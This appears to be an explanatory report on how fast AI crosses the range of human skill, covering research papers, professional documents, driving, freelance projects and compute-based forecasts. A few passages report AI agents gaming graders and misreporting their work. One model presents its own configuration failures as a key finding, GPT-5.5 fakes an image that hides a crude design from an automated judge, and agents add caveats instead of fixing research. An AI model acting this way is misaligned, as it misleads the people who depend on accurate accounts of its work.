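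Both rejected it, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6 and originality grades of 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents had done all the programming without help, and their first ideas closely resembled the researchers' own. They then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as real findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

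The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers unambiguously poor. Two papers is also a tiny sample.

NeurIPS committees reject about three quarters of the papers people submit, so rejection by itself doesn't put AI below the human range. A novice couldn't have done the programming, let alone proposed the experiments that specialists had in mind. AI has therefore entered the human range for AI research, probably by 2025, but as of mid-2026 it was still well short of a good professional. The gap was mostly in judgment, such as knowing when an approach has failed or when a result is worth publishing. Such judgment is much of what forecasters mean by research taste.

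### Do these skills take longer to cross?

The evidence so far suggests that AI does not pass through the human range at the same pace in all skills judged by people. It moved quickly in persuasion and professional documents once anyone measured them. Progress in research looks slow, but AI has not yet reached the top of the human range there.

| Skill | Lowest point on record | Highest point on record | Years |
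|---|---|---|---|
| Typed persuasion | Level with the average person, undated | About November 2025, above elite debaters | Unknown |
| Professional documents | May 2024, 1.15 SDs below the median professional | April 2026, 1.03 SDs above | 1.9, middle of the range |
| Expository prose | None | Late 2025, below the median professional | Not yet crossed |
| AI research | 2025, one workshop paper | Mid-2026, rejected by experts | Not yet crossed |

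Translation isn't in the table because it lacks dates. In 2015 Grace thought that machine translation was gradually moving through the range of human expertise, much as chess programs had. She gave it as an example of a field that is harder to measure, and offered no scores. Anyone who remembers how bad early translation programs were will agree that progress took many years. But we can't tell from that impression when a program first matched a language student or a professional, so translation isn't evidence for either a slow or a quick crossing.

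AI gained 2.2 SDs on GDPval, which tests professional documents, in 23 months, or 1.1 SDs a year. That roughly matches the pace in virology, even though the virology questions have an answer key and the documents can't be scored exactly. It is about a fifth of the pace in competitive programming. The units aren't identical across these tests, and noise from graders makes the gain on GDPval look smaller than it was.

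### Exact rewards in training

People usually expect hard-to-score skills to lag because of how reinforcement learning works. In this training method, a model attempts a problem many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempt that scored well. It works best when the score is correct and easy to produce. A computer can run a program against test cases, or compare a sum with the known answer, millions of times a day.

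Human judges can't keep up with that. On GDPval, an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work, which cost about $86. A million judgments would cost $86 million and take 1.8 million hours, or about 900 people working for a year. If $q$ is 0.82, nearly one in five of those judgments would be wrong, so the developer would have to pay for repeat judgments or accept that training sometimes rewards the worse answer.

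This version of the mechanism explains why virology was slower than programming, even though both have right answers. Developers can generate programming problems at will, but they need virologists to write new virology questions. Speed seems to depend on an unlimited supply of exact scores that are easy to produce, rather than on whether a right answer exists.

AI research offers evidence for the mechanism within a single field. Kirgis and colleagues list several automatically scored tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. Agents can improve a score by trial and error, but they have no score for choosing which hypothesis to test or deciding when to start over.

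But the two kinds of research task also differ in length. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems with automatic scores. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. Those agents date from 2025 or earlier, but the result shows that AI can fall behind on long tasks even when the scoring is exact. The six-day projects may have failed because of their length.

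Another detail from the shadow evaluations doesn't fit the mechanism well. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. So a cheap judge of research quality already existed and was roughly right, at least about bad papers. A developer could in principle use such reviewers to provide rewards in training.

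GDPval also has a cheap automated grader. Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed with human graders 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less than the humans agreed with one another. But a model trained to score well with the grader might learn to make attractive slides, if those get higher scores, instead of doing better work. The problem would be worse for persuasion, because participants in the experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones. A model rewarded for changing their minds would learn to make more claims, whether or not they were true.

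Skill can also carry over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks judged by people. The training on checkable problems that made o1 and o3 better at programming may also have helped with office work, since o3 scored nearly three times as high as GPT-4o on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues found that letting the models reason for longer also raised scores, by up to 6.1 points for GPT-5. Other things changed between GPT-4o and o3, so these results aren't proof, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that training on checkable problems improves only that kind of work. Developers now also train models directly on office work. OpenAI credits part of Astra's performance to targeted training for professional settings.

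### Or just a vague yardstick

The other explanation is that AI crosses these skills as fast as any other, and unreliable judges only make the crossing look long. The effect can be large. Suppose that AI gains one SD a year on professionals, and that we count the crossing from the day AI wins 20% of comparisons to the day it wins 80%. If AI's work is truly better in a share $w$ of comparisons, graders who are right with probability $q$ will report a win rate of

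$$qw + (1-q)(1-w)$$

With perfect graders, AI's win rate rises from 20% to 80% in 1.7 years. With single graders at $q = 0.82$, the same measured rise takes 3.6 years, because AI has to go from being truly better 4% of the time to 96%. The crossing looks about twice as long, though AI improved at the same speed.

| Graders per comparison | Chance that the verdict is right | Apparent crossing time |
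|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 3.6 years |
| 3 | 92% | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 96% | 1.9 years |
| Perfect | 100% | 1.7 years |

The table also suggests a way to test the two explanations. Researchers could keep the work produced by each generation of models, along with work by people from novices to the acknowledged best, and have larger and larger panels judge all of it. If the measurement is the cause, the apparent crossing time will shrink as the panels grow, until it resembles the times for checkable skills of similar width, whereas if training is the cause, it will level off at a longer time. GDPval has most of what this test needs, except work by novices and by people at the very top. Larger panels won't help where judges disagree because they want different things, as readers of fiction do.

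An easier test would have people judge a skill that can also be scored exactly. Programming contests already have exact results for every model since 2024. Human graders could compare the same programs without running them, and their judgments could be used to date when AI reached different levels of human ability. The difference between those dates and the dates from the exact results would show how much delay comes from human judging alone.

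Neither test examines the training mechanism directly. To do that, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on tasks of the same kind and length, one with automatic scores and the other with expert ratings, using the same amount of computing power for each. If the copy trained with automatic scores did much better, that would support the mechanism, especially if its advantage didn't shrink when the experts' ratings became more reliable. Shadow evaluations could help show whether the length of a task matters, since researchers can repeat them with new unpublished papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more with newer models. If agents did as badly on open-ended questions that take a person two days as on those that take months, length would not be the main obstacle.

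## Driving, robots and long paid projects

Driving can be scored exactly, since a car either arrives or doesn't, and police and insurers count the crashes. It has still taken AI decades, partly because the scores are slow to collect. Chess programs can play a million games in a day, but even a poor driver usually goes years without a crash.

### From the desert to driverless taxis

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a 2,800-mile trip across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. A person still had to steer for the other 2%, which was more than 50 miles.

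DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The course was 142 miles long, and the best vehicle covered a little over seven. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Neither race had pedestrians or ordinary traffic. In 2007 DARPA held a race in a mock town with other cars and traffic rules, and six vehicles finished.

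Progress on public roads was much slower than that leap from seven miles to 132. Google started its driverless car project in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars drove a blind man through Austin with nobody else in the car. The project became Waymo, which opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

The best crash comparisons come from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In their 2024 paper, which covers 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was about 80% lower than that of people driving in the same areas, who had about 2.8 per million miles. In their 2025 paper, which covers 56.7 million miles in four cities, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with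 Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo has an interest in these results, but injury crashes and insurance claims are hard to hide.

Deaths are too rare for these mileages to settle. Americans have about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have about 0.7 in 56.7 million. Even a fleet with no deaths at all would have to drive

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.26 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 240 \text{ million miles}$$

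before anyone could say with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human average.

The average driver isn't the top of the human range either. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and a careful driver does better. One person's record can't show how much better. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles, in which an average driver would expect two injury crashes. About 13% of average drivers would have none by luck alone. So crash rates can't identify the best living driver or show when AI passed them.

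### Two definitions of a human-level driver

Under the first definition, AI passed the average person when it became safer per mile on the roads where it operates, which happened between 2023 and 2025. How long it took to get there from novice level depends on who counts as a novice. If a novice is someone who can get around a town in light traffic, AI entered the human range in 2007 and took 16 to 18 years. If a novice is a newly licensed teenager, AI probably entered much later, because teenagers are already very reliable. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have roughly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers, a small gap compared with how much AI had to improve to reach the teenagers' level.

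AI probably spent most of its decades in driving reaching the human range rather than crossing it. The best self-driving vehicle of 2004 went seven miles before it failed, while an average person drives about 360,000 miles between injury crashes. If AI had doubled its distance between failures every year, it would have needed nearly 16 years to close that gap, and fewer than two of those years to get from a teenager's level to an average adult's. These numbers are only illustrative, because getting stuck on a desert bank isn't the same kind of failure as injuring someone.

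By the second definition, the task is to drive wherever a person can. Waymo's taxis run inside areas the company has mapped in detail, can get advice from remote workers, and began carrying the public on freeways only in November 2025. Tesla's system works on most American roads, but the version sold to car owners in 2025 needed a person ready to take over. A licensed teenager can drive alone down a snowy lane she has never seen before. By this standard, it's debatable whether AI has even entered the human range.

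| Definition | Entry | Exit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer per mile on served roads | 2007, finished a course with traffic | 2023–25, safer than the average driver | 16–18 |
| The same, from a licensed novice | Probably by 2020, when public driverless rides began | 2023–25, safer than the average driver | About 3–5 |
| Able to drive wherever a person can | Debatable | Not reached by the end of 2025 | At least 18 since the 2007 race |

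Anyone who cites driving as a slow crossing, or as a fast one, should therefore say which row they mean.

### Drones, table tennis and housework

Robots have beaten human champions at one sport, drone racing. In 2022 Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots, one of them a former world champion of the Drone Racing League. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former world champions in a tournament in Abu Dhabi. Drone racing suits AI unusually well because the track is known, a race lasts only a minute or two, and developers can train the AI in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.

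A table tennis robot that Google DeepMind described in 2024 played 29 matches against people it had never faced. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players but lost to every advanced player, which puts it in the middle of the amateur range.

Housework is much harder for robots. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from Stanford's AI Index that robots succeeded at 12% of real household tasks. Nearly every adult can do these tasks, so even the bottom of the human range is close to 100%. As in driving, AI can improve for years without entering the range. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims "substantial progress on robotics evaluations", but doing well on those tests may be quite different from doing housework in an unfamiliar home.

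Physical skills don't have one typical crossing time. AI surpassed the best drone pilots while it was still failing at basic chores.

### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work on a computer doesn't need a body, but it has some of the same problems. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can finish whole projects that clients have paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very long projects raise the average to 28.9 hours.

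The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced the test, on which the best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Reviewers found poor-quality work, some of it childlike, in 45.6% of the failures and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. In other failures, the files were corrupt or a house changed shape from one view to the next.

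| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | About 38 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen that quotes the ranking of that date. With 240 projects, the figure's margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so chance can't explain its 20-point lead over the previous record.

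Some of the rise came from giving the AI more resources. The first agents had a budget of $30 a project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, most models had $50 and Fable 5 had $150, with up to 24 hours to work and a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report, explains that an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the testing. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, well above the next best model's 8.3%.

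It's hard to say where 41.3% lies in the human range, because only one freelancer did each project. The organisers started with 550 projects and kept the 240 that were complete and professional enough, so the freelancers' versions are probably better than average. A typical freelancer might match them half the time or less, which would put Fable 5.2 near the middle of the profession. Testing this would require hiring other freelancers to do the same projects.

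The graders' reliability is also less certain than it looks. Scale Labs reports that they agreed 94.4% of the time, but when only 2.5% of projects pass, two graders who each passed 2.5% at random would agree 95% of the time. Now that the best model passes on two in five projects, how graders judge borderline cases matters much more.

### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR, which tests how well AI agents work on their own, uses another measure of long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete with 50% probability. It doesn't measure how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

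METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and computer security. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each agent tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ the 50% horizon and $k$ how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance of success is one half.

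OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

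Margondai and colleagues report that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI is moving up through the human range, from intern to senior engineer.

But a task's length doesn't measure the expertise it needs. Sorting out a family's tax papers can take an amateur forty hours, and needs patience more than brilliance. A grandmaster may need only ten seconds to find a chess move that a beginner would never find. METR's times all come from skilled people, so a two-hour task might take a novice a week, or she might not be able to do it at all. A rising horizon therefore doesn't show whether AI has passed the average engineer or the best one. To find that out, METR would need to have people from novice to expert try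 the same tasks, and record their failures as well as their successful times.

Longer projects aren't always harder for AI either. On the Remote Labor Index, models succeed about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which professionals can do quickly but AI still can't, while current models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take people hours. It concludes that time horizons don't work for such a mixture of jobs. METR itself expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

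### Half the time, four times in five, or nearly always

METR also reports an 80% horizon, because few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the 50% horizon is about four times as long as the 80% one. They attribute this ratio to a model with a constant risk of failure, but that model gives a ratio of about three. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its chance of success is $2^{-t/h}$, where $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is then $h \times \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32h$. METR's type of curve gives a ratio of exactly four when $k = 1$.

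For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the two formulas give:

| Chance of success | METR's type of curve, $k = 1$ | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |

An agent that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a day can be trusted only with tasks of a few minutes if it has to be right 99 times in 100. The last row goes far beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. But it finds similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability, and expects the same at higher levels.

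### Why test scores overstate performance at work

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional documents, but passed only 6.3% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI's work with a paid professional's and count a tie as a success. The freelance projects require more kinds of software and more files that have to fit together, which apparently explains the much lower score.

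Even the projects in the Remote Labor Index are more neatly defined than most jobs. The index excludes work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose success takes months to judge. Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession.

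Tests leave out the context people pick up on the job. METR compares its human testers to new hires or outside contractors, who know nothing about the company beyond their instructions. An employee who has worked there for five years knows which customer always pays late and why nobody edits a certain file. A task that METR rates at two hours might take that employee much less time, so AI that matches a contractor can still be far behind an experienced employee.

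AI also does worse when instructions are unclear. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found the same pattern when they gave models Epoch AI's own work and applied the standards it sets for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on model output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had seen many examples of Epoch AI's graphics.

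Hong and colleagues say that a person who handed in any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back. An AI that scores 65% may still finish few tasks, because a task with ten requirements is finished only when all ten are met. If AI had an independent 65% chance of meeting each requirement, it would finish about 1% of such tasks ($0.65^{10}$). At 98% each, it would finish 82%. Requirements aren't independent in practice, and the gap between average score and tasks passed is smaller on Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a test of professional tasks. The top model on that test, Gemini 4 Carbon, averages 77.4% but passes 45.9% of the tasks.

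Rare failures can also be expensive. Suppose an agent saves a company $50 on each invoice it handles, but once in a hundred times makes a mistake that costs $10,000. The company then loses about $50 an invoice on average, even though the agent succeeds 99% of the time. Agents also have trouble recovering from mistakes. Margondai and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a simple simulated business in which every model tested had some runs that entered failure loops and never recovered.

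An average over safe miles would not have predicted how much one failure hurt the taxi company Cruise. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business the next year.

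People can check AI's work before they use it, but checking takes time and skill. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that the actual design was crude. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge had agreed with people about earlier models, but GPT-5.5's work easily fooled it. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%.

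### How long the lag might be

Performance at work need not trail test scores for decades. By September 2025, the best model matched or beat professionals on about 48% of GDPval comparisons. The best model on the Remote Labor Index reached 41% fourteen months later. The tests differ, but if the Remote Labor Index fairly represents messier work, the lag is little more than a year.

The Center for AI Safety now says that the automation rate doubles every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%. As Welingelichte Kringen points out, a percentage can't keep doubling past 100. A more sensible projection uses the odds of passing, which rose about 27-fold in a little over a year. At that pace, the best model would pass 90% of projects around the end of summer 2027. But the remaining projects may be unusually hard, and a single model accounted for just over half of the rise in percentage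 points.

Reliability could also improve quickly. By either formula in the table above, if an agent completes eight-hour tasks half the time, its horizon must double six or seven more times before it completes them 99% of the time. That would take nearly four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only about a year and a half if it doubles every 89 days.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A bad chart does little harm and is easy to spot, so Epoch AI didn't need near-perfect reliability before automating the work. Self-driving taxis had to be more reliable before they could carry passengers, because a crash can't be corrected afterwards.

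Results from the newest models weaken the case for a very short lag. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. None met the standard for an employee. One of them, Fable 5.2, had just doubled the record on the Remote Labor Index, so a large gain on freelance projects evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can finish a piece of work inside an organisation.

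Inside AI companies, where people have the newest models and strong reasons to use them, AI saves much of the time that work takes, but not all of it. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated in late 2026 that AI speeds up Anthropic's AI research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If AI had made some of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, a factor of 1.9 would mean that it had removed 47% of the time, and a factor of 3 would mean 67%.

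## Estimates from computing power, and what forecasters infer from them

Trends over calendar time can't show how fast AI would improve if developers bought computers more slowly or put far more researchers on the problem. Some forecasters therefore split the rate of improvement in two: how many SDs AI gains on people each time effective compute rises tenfold, and how many of these tenfolds developers add in a year. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A developer who trains with five times the computation, using algorithms that are twice as efficient, has added one tenfold. The crossing time is then

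$$\text{crossing time} = \frac{\text{width in SDs}}{\text{SDs per tenfold} \times \text{tenfolds per year}}$$

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI ability by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of human ability. He also thinks effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, which equals about 1.2 tenfold increases. In his example of a profession with 2 million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, so AI would go from the median to the best in $5/(1.2 \times 1.2) \approx 3.5$ years. That excludes the time AI takes to pass novices and the lower half of the profession. Greenblatt warns that 1.2 SDs sounds more precise than it is, and that he means a bit more than 1 SD "with huge error bars".

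### Where the 1.2 comes from

His first source is the gap in SDs between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams. GPT-4 led by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT (for law school admission), 0.5 on the SAT (college), 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE (graduate school), 1.4 on its verbal part, and 1.9 on a school calculus exam, for an average of 1.2. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase.

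Estimates from individual exams range from 0.3 to 1.9 standard deviations (SDs) per tenfold increase in computing power, which explains much of Greenblatt's caution. GPT-4 also scored close to the maximum on one exam, so its true lead there may be larger. Greenblatt admits that he mixes SDs among school-leavers with SDs among working lawyers, which don't represent the same difference in ability, but he doubts that this matters much compared with the other errors.

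He also compares three of OpenAI's reasoning models on Codeforces and on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. He finds that o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and he guesses that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was similar. But the percentiles in OpenAI's paper put o3 1.65 SDs above o1 on Codeforces, so the gain from ten times as much compute may be larger than 1 SD.

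These tenfold increases apply only to reinforcement learning, which was a small part of training at the time, so OpenAI could add them very quickly. That would explain why programming moved so much faster than other skills. At 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase, a gain of 4.1 SDs in nine months requires about 4.6 tenfold increases a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), expects this pace to end once reinforcement learning makes up most of training costs, because developers will then have to pay for each further tenfold increase in full.

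Go suggests a higher figure. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, went from a rating of 2400 to 4000 between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. Greenblatt takes the first rating to be about the level of the 1,000th best human and the second to be somewhat above the best. In a field of 100,000 to a million players that is about 1.9 SDs, for less than three times the compute:

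$$\frac{1.9}{\log_{10}(40/15)} \approx 4.5 \text{ SDs per tenfold}$$

He gives several reasons to discount this. Developers usually shrink a program's learning steps over the course of a run, and the last stage can bring a burst of improvement that a shorter run would also have had at its end. The network was also probably the wrong size for so short a run. The final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. He thinks the figure might fall to about 1 if the program did not search through possible moves during play.

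A calculation like Grace's for chess, but based on brain size, gives an estimate of 2 to 6 standard deviations (SDs) of IQ per tenfold increase in training compute. Greenblatt's version assumes that each SD of brain size adds 12% to volume and 0.3 SDs to IQ. Ten times the volume is then about 20 SDs of brain size, or 6 SDs of IQ. If ten times the volume corresponds to a model that is ten times larger and learns from ten times as much data, those 6 SDs require a hundredfold increase in training compute, which is 3 SDs per tenfold increase.

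He stays near 1.2 because he gives most weight to what language models have done. That seems right for a forecast about language models, but it means the figure is based on a handful of models from one company.

### Changing the inputs

| Changed input | Years |
|---|---|
| None (5 SDs wide, 1.2 SDs per tenfold, 1.2 tenfolds a year) | 3.5 |
| Start at the profession's 1st percentile, so 7.3 SDs wide | 5.1 |
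| 0.6 SDs per tenfold | 6.9 |
| 4 SDs per tenfold, as one might read AlphaGo Zero | 1.0 |
| 0.5 tenfolds a year, or about threefold growth | 8.3 |
| 2.2 tenfolds a year, or about 150-fold growth | 1.9 |

Estimates of growth in effective compute differ mainly in how fast they assume algorithms improve. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that algorithms become five times as efficient each year and that compute grows 2.6-fold. Effective compute then grows 13-fold a year, or 1.1 tenfolds, which gives a crossing time of 3.7 years. The last row of the table takes its figure for algorithms from the title of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post about how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The discussion there gives a rate of 3.5 tenfolds a year from algorithms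 alone for one band of capability, and cites the very wide spread of results as the main evidence that the method is unreliable.

A forecaster can't vary these inputs independently, though. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, then GPT-4 was probably further ahead of GPT-3.5 in effective compute than Greenblatt assumed. The same exam results then imply fewer SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute, which cancels part of the extra speed. Multiplying SDs per tenfold increase by the number of tenfold increases per year gives SDs per year, which researchers can measure without knowing compute. Greenblatt's inputs give 1.4 SDs a year, somewhat faster than the roughly 1 SD a year in virology.

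The split adds little to a measured rate per year for someone who expects compute to keep growing at its recent pace. It is useful when that pace changes.

### Rank order

Greenblatt also measures AI progress by rank instead of SDs. By this measure, each tenfold increase in effective compute improves AI's rank among professionals 20-fold, for example from 1,000th to 50th. He thinks this factor is roughly constant throughout the top quarter of a profession.

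The two measures differ in how quickly AI runs out of people to overtake. If $E$ is the number of tenfolds and $a$ a constant, the share of people who are still better than AI shrinks roughly as $10^{-aE}$ under rank order and as $10^{-(aE)^2}$ under SDs. With 1.2 tenfolds a year and his profession of 2 million, they give these times:

| From rank | To rank | Months, by SDs | Months, by rank order |
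|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 8 | 4 |
| 300,000 | 50,000 | 8 | 6 |
| 50,000 | 2,700 | 8 | 10 |
| 2,700 | 63 | 8 | 13 |
| 63 | 1 | 8 | 14 |

The two measures give similar totals, 3.5 and 3.8 years, even if one applies rank order below the top quarter, where Greenblatt doesn't vouch for it. But the time between AI matching the person ranked 63rd in a field and passing the best person is eight months by one measure and more than a year by the other.

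He prefers SDs overall but expects rank order to fit better near the top of the human range because, as he understands the record, AI has taken longer to get past top people than steady gains in SDs would imply. Chess ratings partly support this, since programs gained about 72 points a year as beginners and 28 just before they overtook the champions. But slower growth in computing power or less interest from sponsors might also have caused that slowdown, which makes it hard to use calendar records to choose between measures of compute.

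He thinks rank order predicts too slow an improvement above the human range. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could train today with a very large budget would be 3 to 8 tenfold increases past the point where programs first beat the best human, and he is confident that it would beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under rank order with a factor of 20, the program would be the best of only about $20^3 = 8{,}000$ Earths if the gap is 3 tenfold increases, but the best of about 26 billion if the gap is 8. The example therefore counts against rank order only if the true gap is in the lower part of his range.

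### Why the old crossings took decades

Suppose that the computing power available to a field doubles every two years, as Grace assumed for chess, and that nothing else improves. The field then gains only 0.15 tenfolds a year. With the same width and the same 1.2 SDs per tenfold as before, the crossing takes

$$\frac{5}{1.2 \times 0.15} \approx 28 \text{ years}$$

instead of 3.5. If better algorithms contribute as much as hardware, it takes 14. A skill could therefore have taken decades in the last century and take a few years now without being any narrower.

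Chess programs also gained less from each tenfold increase in computing power. Grace's figure of 30 to 60 rating points per doubling of hardware is equivalent to 100 to 200 points per tenfold increase, or a third to two thirds of an SD if one SD is 300 points. Hardware that doubled every two years would have added 15 to 30 points a year, but programs gained about 43 points a year on average between 1957 and 2006. The difference must have come from better programs and from people building or renting larger machines, as IBM did with Deep Blue.

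Compute for AI now grows much faster than chips improve, because developers spend more each year. If the computing that a fixed budget buys still doubled every two years, it would grow 1.4-fold a year. To reach the 2.6-fold annual growth in METR's model, spending would also have to grow about 1.8-fold a year. The same model has the number of human researchers doubling every year until 2029, and computer chess in the 1970s had no comparable growth.

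These rates can't last, and METR's model assumes that after 2029 staff grows by 10% a year and compute growth slows, from a doubling in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers need compute for their experiments. In its model, the growth rate of AI's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. OpenAI's research compute and its agents' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. This is weak evidence for the model, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will look related, even if neither affects the other, and the compute figures rely on guesses about which chips OpenAI used and what it paid.

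If the proportional rule also holds for SDs, compute growth of 1.25-fold a year would cut the total from 1.1 orders of magnitude a year to about 0.26, and crossing 5 SDs would take 16 years. For a skill that AI reaches only in the 2050s, the crossing could then be as slow as it was for draughts or poker, unless AI has taken over the research by then.

### When effort rises suddenly

In a forum thread, one participant worried about what AlphaGo's nineteen-month rise through the professional ranks implies for general-purpose AI. If general-purpose AI followed the same pattern as Go, it would match the average person first, and years later a single project would pass through the rest of the human range in a few months. That felt wrong to him, and he asked how to estimate the time properly.

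The reply was that the fast crossing mostly reflected how quickly DeepMind scaled up the effort. If a program is as good as the median person and someone then puts vastly more money and talent into it, reaching the level of the best human within a year isn't very surprising. General-purpose AI is different, on this view, because investment will already be enormous by the time it approaches the average person's ability. A company can turn a $1 million project into a $1 billion one in a couple of years, but the same thousandfold increase for a $100 billion project would take $100 trillion, about what the whole world produces in a year.

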